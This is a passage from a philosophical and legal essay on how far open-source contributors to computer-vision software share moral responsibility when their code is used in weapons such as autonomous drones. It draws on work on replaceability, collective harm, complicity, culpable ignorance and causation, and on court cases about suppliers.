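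Some parts of the chain are better candidates for collective responsibility than the chain as a whole. The detector project has maintainers, a common aim and a way of deciding which changes to accept. If its members agree to publish a version with a dangerous fault, others can reasonably hold the project responsible for that decision. This does not make the project responsible for everything a weapons firm does with the detector.

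This is a difficulty for van de Poel and colleagues' definition, which requires a group that is responsible for the outcome. If the chain is not such a group, then a death for which no individual is to blame is not a problem of many hands under that definition, though it may be a terrible outcome for which no one is responsible. Writers on supply chains use the term more loosely, for almost any case where the number of contributors makes responsibility hard to assign.

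Van de Poel and colleagues also describe "occasional collections", groups that have no common aim but that we could reasonably expect to organise to prevent harm or do good. Virginia Held argued similarly in 1970 that strangers on a train may share responsibility for failing to act if they watch one passenger attack another when together they could easily stop him. The book's example is a planned manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organisations and government bodies. Those parties could find one another and negotiate. Most people whose holiday photographs are in COCO cannot, but the maintainers of the largest vision libraries could probably arrange a call within a week. If any upstream group has a duty to organise, it is a small group like this one rather than the whole chain.

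AI supply chains grew with little shared planning, and Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that people have become too used to the resulting lack of organisation. In their view, the lack of planning led participants to assume that they had minimal responsibility, which suits the more powerful ones. But people set up these chains and could organise them differently.

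### How contributors see their own role

Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open source and academia for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*. Responsible AI guidelines are meant to make engineers consider how their systems might cause harm, but the interviewees often thought the guidelines' questions were outside their power, abilities or responsibility. They left some of the work to low-status staff or believed it belonged to the person before or after them in the supply chain.

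*Thinking Upstream* (Widder, 2023) reports that developers near the top of the supply chain regarded their work as too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unable to repair problems they had inherited. If both groups act on these beliefs, nobody deals with a problem that starts in a general-purpose component and causes harm only in a finished product. The beliefs do not settle who is responsible, since an engineer can be sincerely mistaken in thinking that a question is none of her business.

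In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues studied one project that makes software for deepfakes, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. They chose it because its leaders had taken a public stand against unethical uses, including pornography made without the subject's consent. A leader posted an invitation in the project's chat server, and 11 people, including developers, moderators and users, completed interviews. All identified as male, and most were from the United States and Europe.

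The interviewees gave several reasons why they could do little about misuse. Leaders appealed to Freedom 0, the free-software principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose, and said that their licence left them no control. Some compared the software to paint or Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Many also thought that deepfakes would spread whatever they did. This argument about replaceability may or may not excuse them.

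They were less passive in practice than these reasons suggest. Leaders refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography, and banned some of them from the project's forums. Outside pressure played a part. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub, which hosts its code, had put it behind a login page. The leaders adopted a code of conduct to get the login page removed. GitHub had more influence over the project than any single user did, though it was not in charge of everyone who used the software.

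One leader also learned from crash reports that people were using the software for pornography. He said he tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the program and he could not stop people using it anyway. A contributor in his position cannot appeal to the accountability horizon, because he could see some of the misuse and preferred not to look. This is close to the deliberate ignorance that Thompson refuses to excuse. The volunteer is in a different position if nothing users sent her mentioned a drone.

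Widder and colleagues also point out that open code lets outsiders find and fix faults but does little to stop someone from using sound code for a bad purpose. Openness might therefore help prevent a mistaken strike on a minibus, but not a deliberate one.

Small interview studies are good at finding out which reasons people give and poor at measuring how common the reasons are. Suppose that a share *p* of all contributors holds some view, and a researcher interviews *n* of them at random. The chance that she meets the view at least once is

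1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one contributor in ten holds a view, the chance that at least one interviewee holds it is about 69% with 11 interviews and 94% with 27. But if half of 27 random interviewees held it, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The interviewees in the deepfake study were volunteers from a single project, so even that range would understate the uncertainty. The researchers warn against generalising to other open-source communities, and note that what people say in an interview may differ from what they do.

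It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to weapons. A 2019 study cited by Widder and colleagues found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, so contributors to the project almost certainly knew about its main misuse. Contributors to an object detector have no comparable figure for weapons. Some may give the same reasons as the deepfake developers, but others may never have thought about their work being used in weapons.

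### Dividing responsibility by degrees

If people at each end of a supply chain expect the other end to deal with a problem, one answer is to give each of them a share of the responsibility. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, propose allocating responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. They are writing about regulating organisations that use AI, such as banks and online platforms, not about weapons. Microsoft, which supplies AI services, helped to fund the work. Under their proposal, the organisation that uses the AI remains primarily responsible, but regulators also consider the developers and integrators who shaped the risk. Otherwise, they argue, that organisation has to answer for risks it can neither understand nor control. They also recognise that reasonable choices can combine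 to cause harm for which nobody is fully morally responsible.

In the minibus case, the armed force would bear the most responsibility because it decided to launch the drone. The weapons firm would also bear a large share, since it knew the purpose, trained the detector on military vehicles and could have tested it on minibuses. A company that sold the firm a pretrained detector might bear less, depending on what it knew about its customer. The volunteer who contributed a patch would bear some of the least, because she did not know about the weapon, had no control over it and could have done little to prevent the strike.

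This ranking is plausible, but the proposal has no formula for combining the four factors. If a complete lack of knowledge reduces a share of responsibility to zero, the volunteer has none. If the factors are added together, she has a small share because her patch helped. That might be acceptable when a regulator is deciding who should pay for testing, but it is harder to defend as a way of assigning blame, because someone can make a useful contribution without being at fault.

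Making responsibility grow with knowledge also risks rewarding ignorance, because it gives the deepfake developer a reason not to read his crash reports. Reed and colleagues see the same danger in regulated firms, which can plausibly claim ignorance if they monitor their systems as little as possible. Making responsibility also depend on a person's capacity to prevent harm reduces this incentive, because someone who could easily have read a warning could often have acted on it.

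The proposal is easiest to apply to suppliers that regulators can reach. Britain's financial regulator, for example, requires firms to ensure that their outsourcing suppliers disclose important problems and give the regulator access to data. A drone maker that downloads a free library usually has no contract with its authors that would require this. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* has a similar limit. It argues that institutions should fairly assign responsibility to individuals, which an army can do for its commanders and a weapons firm for its engineers. Neither can assign a role to a volunteer who has never heard of them, so any responsibility she has for the strike must come from what she did and what she could have known.

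## Causal contribution, and whether refusing would change anything

If the drone's video and software survive, investigators can test whether the volunteer's patch played a part in the strike by running the video through the detector with the patch and without it. A detector gives each possible object a score between 0 and 1, and reports only objects that score above a cut-off, say 0.5. If the minibus scores 0.93 both times because it was large and sharp in the picture, her patch contributed nothing. If it scores 0.93 with the patch and 0.88 without, the patch had an effect, but the drone would have detected the minibus anyway. If it scores 0.56 with the patch and 0.41 without, the drone needed the patch to detect the minibus.

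It is debatable whether an unneeded contribution like this last one matters. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that everyone who votes for the winning party helps cause its victory and is partly responsible for it, even if the party has thousands of votes to spare. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a philosophy blog post, accepts the causal claim but questions its moral significance.

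The test also has a limit. It removes the patch and puts nothing in its place, whereas in reality somebody else might have written a similar one. Some of the deepfake developers defended their work in this way, and the full argument has four steps:

1. If the volunteer had refused, someone else would have written an equally good patch, or the weapons firm would have picked another detector.
2. The firm would therefore have had an equally good weapon just as soon.
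3. The family in the minibus would therefore have died anyway.
4. She therefore did nothing wrong by contributing.

The argument is strongest for popular components, which have many contributors and many rivals. For example, other people kept releasing new versions of YOLO after Joseph Redmon gave up computer-vision research. The first three steps are factual claims that may be true of one component and false of another. The fourth is a moral claim that could be false even if the others are true.

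### A job that someone else will take

Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this argument in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George is a chemist in poor health with small children, and he cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will continue without him and that, if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with more zeal. Utilitarians judge acts by their results, so Williams thinks they must tell George to take the job and find the answer obvious.

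Williams doubts that George should obviously take the weapons research job, and many readers doubt that he should take it at all. If only results matter, George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist does after George refuses as for what he does himself. Williams thinks this ignores the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". George's objection to weapons research is part of how he has chosen to live, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of another man's plans.

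Jonathan Glover defended the opposite view in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He saw how much the excuse that someone else would do the work could permit, since there is always someone willing to be a hired killer or a torturer. But he thought critics should answer it by looking harder at the consequences. A scientist who turns down weapons work may find more useful research to do, while the person who takes the job instead might never have looked for any. Her refusal may make the work less respectable among her colleagues, and she can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. If she takes the job and secretly works slowly, she has to keep up a deception that may spread to the rest of her life.

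Williams had considered effects like these and thought them too speculative to change the answer in George's case. Glover conceded that they sometimes don't occur. An unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing, and he thought the balance of consequences could favour her taking the job. He was suspicious of people who would still refuse in order to preserve their own moral purity, because others may be harmed as a result.

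George's case differs from the volunteer's because the laboratory has only one vacancy, and by taking it he keeps the zealous chemist out. An open-source project can take any number of contributors. If the volunteer writes the patch, the firm's own engineer can spend the time on something else, perhaps the code that steers the drone into its target. A contributor therefore can't usually claim to be keeping a worse person away from the work. A maintainer is more like George, because she decides which changes go in, and a less careful person might replace her if she left.

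### Contributions too small to matter

People often confuse two excuses, "someone else would have done it" and "my part was too small to matter", which Julia Nefsky separates in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* (2015). If eight people push a car that needs only six, one can stop and the car will still get up the hill, but the others have to push harder to replace her. In other cases the result is the same even if nobody replaces the missing effort. A Flickr user with one photograph in COCO can use the second excuse even if nobody would have supplied another picture.

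Derek Parfit's example of the harmless torturers, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), shows what is wrong with the excuse that one's contribution was too small to matter. In Nefsky's version, a thousand people each turn a dial up by one notch. Each notch increases the current through a victim by too little for him to feel, but together they put him in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have suffered just as much without her notch. Parfit replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

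This reply needs a rule for deciding who is in the set. Parfit proposed some rules but later admitted that they left out people whose acts make no difference, whom he had meant to include. The gap matters in a software supply chain, where the set might include the weapons firm's engineers, everyone who ever improved the detector, or the rangers who asked for the patch. Under a rule that includes everyone, the rangers acted wrongly by reporting that the detector missed seals.

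Glover tried to give each person a share of the harm instead. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices any one bandit's theft, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan objected that a person's share does not measure the difference their act makes. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four could have done it. Glover's method credits each rescuer with five lives, so it implies that the fifth was right to stay even if she could have left and saved one more person.

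Kagan's own answer is that small acts have a small chance of making a large difference. He imagines a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands should expect her purchase to add

(1/25) × 25 = 1 chicken

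More generally, if *n* people act and one of them, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*. If each act also brings a benefit of *g*/*n*, Kagan condemns the act when *B* is larger than *g*.

A detector's cut-off works in a similar way. Suppose the volunteer's patch raises scores by 0.04, the cut-off is 0.5, and the old scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The patch then pushes over the cut-off the 4% of objects that used to score between 0.46 and 0.5. It changes nothing for most sightings, but over a thousand of them it adds about 40 detections.

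Nefsky objected in 2011 that Kagan had not shown that every case has such a trigger. Pain might grow from nothing to agony without any single notch making a difference that the victim can feel, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky exposed serious gaps in Kagan's argument without refuting his conclusion. He argues that every such case has a threshold, but that it may be imperceptible, so crossing it need not cause any harm that matters. This dispute affects the torturers more than the volunteer, because neither a drone hitting a minibus nor a death happens by imperceptible degrees.

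Another objection, which applies more directly to software, is that supply chains contain buffers. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another post on the same blog, attributes this argument to Mark Budolfson. A customer who knows that a shop routinely throws away spare chickens may be confident that she is far from any threshold, in which case the average effect of a purchase is a poor guide to the effect of hers. Similarly, if almost every vehicle already scores above 0.9, a patch that adds 0.04 will almost never change a detection. A contributor can check this by measuring how many detections her patch changes on test pictures.

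Kagan's calculation also depends on nobody replacing the missing act. If another customer buys every chicken that the first one leaves on the shelf, her restraint saves no chickens. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, therefore distinguishes open cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, from closed cases, where it is already settled. She treats George's case as closed because Williams stipulates that someone else will do the research. A contributor seldom has such a guarantee, so her claim that a weapon was inevitable is usually a forecast.

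### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argued that people can be accountable for what they do together even if none of them makes a difference alone. He based this accountability on a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in a shared project. If some friends are building a sandcastle, one who fetches water is taking part if she means to wet the sand, but not if she means to pour it over somebody's head. The members also need to have roughly the same project in mind.

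Kutz's notion of accountability is broader than blame. Suppose two people go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks. The one fetching drinks did nothing wrong, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology or help with the cost, because the picnic was his too. Nefsky points out that this does not by itself explain why anyone should refuse to take part in a harmful project. For that, Kutz also needs the claim that it is wrong to join a project one expects to do harm.

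Someone who only published code will rarely meet Kutz's condition. The volunteer and the detector's maintainers shared the project of making the detector better at finding small objects. If a maintainer carelessly released a version that deleted users' files, the volunteer might owe those users something, as the picnicker owes the gardener. But she never intended to do her part in building a drone, and publishing code for anyone to use does not mean that she shares every user's plans.

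Other contributors do meet the condition. The Ukrainian volunteers who labelled images for the defence ministry intended to help its work. A maintainer who fixed a fault to help a drone firm get its weapon ready for a trial would also meet it, even if the firm's engineers could have fixed the fault themselves in an afternoon. A maintainer who knows that armed forces use her library and keeps improving it for everyone is a harder case, because she foresees the military use without intending it. She lacks the participatory intention, but she may be to blame on a theory that requires only knowledge.

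Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed in 2020 to drop the requirement of intention. On their view, a person takes part in causing a harm if she adds to whatever produces it and enough other people add to it too. The volunteer would count as taking part if her patch improved the drone's aim at all. In reply, Nefsky imagines a villain who floods a canal to drown a man who cannot swim. A bystander jumps in to rescue him, and her body raises the water by an amount too small to matter. By Wieland and van Oeveren's rule, she has taken part in the attempted drowning, which is absurd.

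Nefsky objects to Kutz's view on the grounds that an act completely useless to a project hardly counts as doing one's part in it. Otherwise, a person could do her part by holding up a supportive banner. Nefsky concludes that the act must be able to help bring about the outcome, though she thinks it can help without being decisive. By this standard, the maintainer who fixes the drone firm's fault still takes part, because the firm needed the fix and got it from her.

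### How much delay a refusal buys

A refusal can also make a difference by delaying a weapon that somebody will build eventually. Suppose that a contributor suspects a firm wants a feature for a drone, and is deciding whether to write it. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. If nobody supplies the feature, the firm will finish *D* = 8 weeks late. There are *k* other people who might supply it, and each has a chance *q* of doing so soon enough to avoid any delay. If their chances are independent, her refusal delays the weapon with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ, and the expected delay is

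*D* × (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With three possible substitutes who each have a 50% chance, this comes to 8 × 0.125 = 1 week. The result depends heavily on the number of substitutes and on *q*, which reflects how rare the contributor's skill is.

| Possible substitutes | Chance that each steps in on time | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 8 weeks |
| 1 | 50% | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 50% | 1 week |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3 hours |
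| 3 | 90% (common skill) | 1.3 hours |
| 3 | 10% (rare skill) | 5.8 weeks |

A rare skill often increases *D* as well. If the firm needed 26 weeks to manage without a specialist, the expected delay in the last row would rise to about 19 weeks. The volunteer's patch is probably closer to the rows that show 1.3 hours, though she could check this by seeing how quickly other people have fixed similar faults.

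Suppose that the finished weapon would wrongfully kill one person every ten weeks, and that a late start shortens its time in use. An expected delay of one week would then prevent 0.1 deaths on average, and a delay of 1.3 hours would prevent about 0.0008. But popularity does not always make a refusal pointless, because popular components tend to have more users as well as more substitutes. If refusing to add a feature delayed a hundred such weapons by 1.3 hours each, it would prevent about 0.08 deaths in total, nearly as many as delaying a single weapon by a week.

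The assumption that the substitutes are independent matters even more. It could be wrong, because they may all depend on the same framework or lack the same test data. If there is a 10% chance that a shared obstacle stops all ten, and they otherwise act independently as before, the expected delay rises from 1.3 hours to almost six days. A contributor who only counts the other projects that could do a job can therefore be far too confident that one of them will.

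Refusals can also reinforce one another. If each substitute has a 50% chance of stepping in, each one who drops out doubles the expected delay from the next refusal. Glover called this sort of process a spiral, and gave the example of people abandoning a currency because others are doing so. He warned that it is hard to know where a spiral starts or how fast it will go. A well-known maintainer is more likely to start one than a volunteer who wrote one patch.

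The volunteer's refusal would still have hurt the rangers, who would also have had to wait for a detector that could find small animals. If she had foreseen some military use, she would have had to weigh their certain loss against a small chance of preventing a death. If she could have helped the rangers privately, that would have been better than either refusing or publishing.

### When the direction is unclear

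So far the calculation assumes that delaying the feature reduces harm. That is reasonable for a feature that helps a militia find villagers, but much less so for a detector that confuses minibuses with armoured cars, because improving it might save some of the passengers.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that an army's drones come across a minibus on 100 missions and mistake it for an armoured car 10% of the time. They hit 10 minibuses. A patch cuts the error rate to 4%, so they would hit only 4 over the same number of missions. But the army may trust the improved drones more and use them more often. At 200 missions they would hit 8 minibuses, still fewer than before, but at 300 they would hit 12. The break-even point is 250 missions, and the contributor who wrote the patch cannot know whether the army will exceed it.

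The likely effect of her patch depends partly on the kind of error it corrects. If it stops the detector from reporting armoured cars that aren't there, it raises precision and is more likely to spare people. If it helps the detector find small objects it used to miss, as the volunteer's did, it raises recall, which gives an army more targets, some of them mistaken.

The effect also depends on what the army would do without the drone. A drone with a mediocre detector may kill fewer bystanders than unguided artillery would, but it adds to the danger if the army would otherwise leave the road alone. Williams stipulated that George knew his refusal would make things worse. A contributor may make a difference without knowing whether it is for better or worse, and then she isn't entitled to claim either that her code saves lives or that it kills people.

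If a maintainer has no evidence about whether her work will increase or reduce deaths, the expected effect on deaths gives her no reason to refuse or to go on. Often, though, she has some evidence. If she gets a report that a drone has repeatedly struck civilian vehicles, she can find out which errors are involved. She may also be able to reduce the number of deaths, for example by publishing a list of vehicles that the detector confuses.

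### What replaceability excuses

Suppose the first three steps of the argument are true, and the family would have died whatever the volunteer did. Then their relatives could not truthfully tell her that refusing would have saved the family. This is a real excuse, and it affects how much she should regret the patch and perhaps what she owes. It is weaker if refusing would have delayed the weapon by even a few weeks, because the minibus might not have been on that road by then.

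The fourth step still doesn't follow. Nefsky describes a man who is certain to shoot and kill a victim. A second man knows this and fires at the same moment, causing no extra pain. The second man makes no difference to the death, yet hardly anyone would say he did nothing wrong. Nefsky thinks that explaining why people have reason not to cause an inevitable harm is a separate, unsolved problem. Williams would say the second man is answerable for his own act, and on Kutz's view he is to blame if he meant to join in the killing. A strict consequentialist has to look for side effects, or say that the second man has a terrible character but made nothing worse.

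A contributor who knowingly tunes a detector for a militia is in much the same position as the second gunman. The militia could have found another programmer, but she was the one who agreed to help. The volunteer's patch may have played just as large a part in a killing, but she did not know there would be one. Her best defence is therefore her ignorance, which she would have even if nobody else could have written the patch.

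## What contributors could foresee, and the choices others make after them

The volunteer can give the family's relatives two reasons not to blame her. She did not know that her patch would go into a weapon, and somebody else chose to attack. The second reason depends partly on the first, because another person's choice excuses her less if she could have foreseen it.

### Three things a contributor may know

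A contributor who says "I didn't know" could mean that she did not know any armed force would use her component, that she did not know a particular army or firm was using it, or that she knew who was using it but not the wrong they were planning. She may be telling the truth in some of these senses but not in others.

By 2026, after CSIS's study and the Ukrainian defence ministry's announcements, the maintainer of a well-known vision library can hardly claim to be unaware of military use in general.

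A contributor may still know nothing about particular users. The maintainers of Voron's tools could learn from Root-Nation that one developer means to give his model to Ukraine's military, but no library's contributors can learn from the V2U's published parts lists that they helped build it. Evidence that their work contributed to a wrong is even scarcer. A contributor who reads that V2Us dived at people in a market cannot tell whether her code was involved.

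A maintainer who knows only that soldiers are among her users has little to act on. Armed forces also use public software for maps, payrolls and hospitals, and she cannot tell whether she is helping to run a hospital, carry out a lawful strike or commit a massacre.

The date of a contribution also matters. Reports from 2025 cannot make a patch from 2021 reckless, but they do affect how others may judge a patch she writes or a question she answers in 2026.

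Messages from users can tell her more than news reports can. How far a message should change her mind depends on how much likelier a weapon maker is to send it than anyone else is. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the message = odds before it × (chance that a weapon maker sends it ÷ chance that another user sends it)

Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 people who ask about aerial footage is building a weapon, so the odds are 1 to 199. A ranger is about as likely as a weapons firm to complain that the detector misses small objects, so that complaint leaves the odds unchanged. But a weapon maker might be 1,000 times as likely as anyone else to ask how to keep a moving car in the centre of the picture until the aircraft hits it. That question would raise the odds to 1,000 to 199, a probability of about 83%. A maintainer who answers it without asking what it is for can't plead ignorance afterwards,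 as the volunteer who had heard only about seals can.

### When ignorance is no excuse

The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), described a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know the danger, but would have known if he had read his medical journal. Smith separated the doctor's earlier failure to learn from the later act he does in ignorance, and asked whether he is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal.

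Gideon Rosen argued in 2004 that such blame is harder to establish than people think. If ignorance excuses a person unless she is to blame for it, critics have to find an earlier failure, such as the unread journal. If she did not realise that this failure was wrong either, they have to look further back. They can stop only when they find a moment when she knowingly did wrong, and Rosen thought that people can rarely be confident of having found one.

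George Sher disagreed in *Who Knew?* (2009), arguing that people can be responsible for failing to notice what somebody in their position should have noticed, if the failure comes from their own attitudes and habits of mind. In one of his examples, a woman leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a quarrel there and forgets the dog. She never knowingly does wrong, yet most people would blame her.

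A maintainer who has never thought about weapons is therefore probably innocent on Rosen's view, but may be to blame on Sher's. Sher's view requires a standard for people in her position, which is easier to set for some contributors than for others. The doctor belongs to a profession that expects him to keep up. A company that sells detectors has invoices, customers' names and staff who could check them. A volunteer maintainer has none of these, and if she wrote to everyone who downloaded the code, a militia could lie to her. It is hard to blame her for not making inquiries that would have taken a lot of work and found nothing.

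Deliberate ignorance is easier to judge. Lawyers call it wilful blindness, and the U.S. Supreme Court defined it in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A maintainer does not meet this test just by never searching the web for her library's name and the word "drone". She probably meets it if users start naming their military units in bug reports and she stops asking users who they are so that she won't see the answers.

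### When somebody else chooses to kill

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959) is the classic account of how later choices affect causation. It holds that a free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain when the person who does it intends the harm. If a man drops a lighted cigarette in dry bracken and an ordinary breeze fans the flames until the forest burns down, he caused the fire. But if the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. An abnormal coincidence can also break the chain.

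They offered this as an account of the common sense that judges rely on. In *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, Summers checked it against work in experimental psychology and found good support for both principles, choice and abnormality. The experiments are evidence of how people pick out causes, but they can't settle whether people are right to excuse everyone who acted earlier.

If a commander sees a family in the minibus and orders the drone to attack, he is like the stranger with the petrol. In Hart and Honoré's sense he, not the volunteer, caused the deaths, even if tests show that the drone could not have detected the minibus without her patch. His choice does less to relieve her of responsibility if it was not free or informed. Likewise, an intelligence officer who falsely tells him that the minibus is full of soldiers cannot escape responsibility by pointing to the commander's decision.

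An earlier person may also have had a duty to guard against the later act. In the 1948 English case *Stansbie v Troman*, a decorator working alone in a house left the front door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the court held the decorator liable because he should have taken care to keep thieves out. A volunteer has no such duty towards everyone her code might affect, but a company that promises to screen its customers and then sells to a militia without checking is much more like the decorator.

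Someone else's later choice also does not excuse a person who knowingly provides the means. If a shopkeeper sells poison to a man who says he wants it to kill his wife, and the man kills her with it, the shopkeeper is an accomplice. The law of complicity exists largely for people like the shopkeeper, who would otherwise escape liability because somebody else caused the death. Likewise, a militia's free choice to hunt villagers does not excuse a contributor who knows the militia wants her detector for that purpose.

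Joel Feinberg objected in 1970 that Hart and Honoré gave too much weight to whether the later act was voluntary. He argued that the more predictable a choice is, the less it relieves the person who made it possible of responsibility. Someone who leaves the keys in a car on a street where thieves strike every night can't blame the whole loss on the thief's free choice. By this reasoning, each public report of weapons firms using public detectors weakens a contributor's excuse. But the reports make it predictable that somebody will build a weapon, and give much less reason to expect that a commander will turn it on a family. Feinberg's objection therefore matters more to people who oppose the weapons themselves than to those who object only to crimes committed with them.

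### When the machine selects the target

An autonomous weapon makes no choice in Hart and Honoré's sense. Suppose a program attacks anything its detector scores above 0.5, and a minibus scores 0.56. The program compared two numbers without deliberating or intending anyone's death, so its selection can't break the causal chain. Investigators have to go back to the last human decision, the decision to launch the weapon.

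Whether that decision breaks the chain depends on what the commander knew. If he sends the drone to attack every vehicle on a road that he knows refugees are using, he has chosen their deaths just as if he had marked the minibus on a screen, and his launch breaks the chain. If the weapons firm told him that the drone attacks only armoured vehicles, he was misinformed and did not intend to kill a family, so his launch does not break it. The chain then leads back to whoever at the firm hid the detector's errors or never measured them.

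The firm's engineers chose freely to build a weapon, but they did not intend to kill this family either, and they may have relied on someone else's false assurance. If the detector's maintainers had found that it confused minibuses with armoured cars, and had published test results that concealed this, the chain of responsibility could extend past the engineers to them. So when a machine selects the targets, there is one fewer human choice that might shield an upstream contributor.

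A contributor can also lose this shield when a person approves the strike. An operator who does so because his screen wrongly labels a minibus as an armoured car is as misinformed as the commander who launched the drone. In both cases the causal chain may lead back to the volunteer, but she is not at fault, because her patch was sound and she hid nothing.

### Suppliers who knew the buyer and the use

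Courts have often had to decide whether a supplier of ordinary goods shares the guilt for what a customer did with them. Their judgments are useful here because judges had to work out which facts about the supplier mattered. The verdicts do not settle who is morally to blame, partly because legislators may protect a trade and a court may lack the power to hear a case.

In March 1946, a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a pest-control firm. According to *The Zyklon B Case*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's report of the trial, the firm was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a pesticide made of prussic acid. It took the orders, and the manufacturer sent the gas directly to customers, including the SS. By early 1944, Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, said its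 members had to be sure that Allied nationals had died from the gas, that the firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was for killing people.

The gas had a legitimate use against lice. Bruno Tesch, who owned the firm, denied knowing of any other use, and his lawyer argued that supplying a material with a legitimate use was not a war crime even if Tesch did know. But a former bookkeeper testified that he had read a report in which Tesch proposed killing people the same way as vermin and said he would train SS men to do it.

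The evidence against Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, was much weaker. No witness or document showed directly that he knew about the killings. The prosecution inferred it from his job, since he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year and could read Tesch's reports. The judge advocate added that Weinbacher earned commission on the profits, and asked whether he was likely to have watched the sales figures. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing even a million people took so little gas, compared with killing insects, that the deliveries would not have looked odd. This is a good objection by Bayes' rule, because an order isn't evidence of murder if it would look the same whether the buyer was killing lice or people.

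The court convicted both men, and the British hanged them. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the senior technician. The judge advocate had advised that if Drosihn could neither influence nor prevent the deliveries, he was not guilty even if he knew their purpose. A contributor who learns of a misuse after publishing her code is in a similar position for the copies a militia already has, but she can still withhold the next update.

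The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,100 tons of thiodiglycol, a textile-industry chemical that is also one of the last ingredients in making mustard gas. According to the Dutch appeal court's findings, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he provided at least 38% of Iraq's thiodiglycol from 1980 to 1988. From 1985 Iraq depended on him completely, because other suppliers had pulled out as international pressure grew. The appeal court assumed that he acted only for money and had no sympathy with the regime's aims, but still found him guilty of complicity in war crimes.

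The appeal judges acquitted Van Anraat of complicity in genocide, as the trial court had done. The International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat* explains that the trial judges found no proof that he knew Iraq would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. But the appeal court was satisfied that he knew Iraq could and would use chemical weapons against its enemies, according to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*, a journal article on the judgment. The same shipments therefore made him an accomplice to war crimes but not to genocide.

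Van Anraat also made the excuse that the attacks would have happened without him. Dawn's *Dutchman jailed for selling chemicals to Iraq* reports that the presiding judge told him he could not use that argument. It was also a weak argument because he had become the only supplier.

The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2009 but took six months off his 17-year sentence because the proceedings were slow. According to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009), the court treated his continued supply after the gas attack on Halabja in March 1988 as a sign of intent. The appeal court had dated his last shipments to about the time of that attack, so his earlier deliveries, made while Iraq was already using gas, are firmer evidence of intent.

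Dutch law allows a supplier to be convicted without being certain that war crimes will follow. *The “Kouwenhoven” Case* (2021), a law report, concerns Guus Kouwenhoven, a timber trader whom a Dutch court convicted in 2017 for supplying arms to Charles Taylor's government in Liberia. The judges applied a test of "conditional intent", which is met if the defendant consciously accepted the probability that war crimes would follow. A contributor who continues despite thinking it 83% likely that she is helping a murderous militia might meet that test.

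### General supply in American courts

American judges have been more protective of suppliers who treat everyone alike. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for aiding and abetting it, arguing that the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and did too little to stop it. As the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains, the judges unanimously dismissed the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. The companies had only given ISIS the same services they gave everyone and then failed to remove the group.

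The companies in that case knew more than most upstream contributors do. They knew that ISIS used their products and committed atrocities, though not that it was planning this attack. That knowledge was not enough to make them liable without some special treatment of ISIS.

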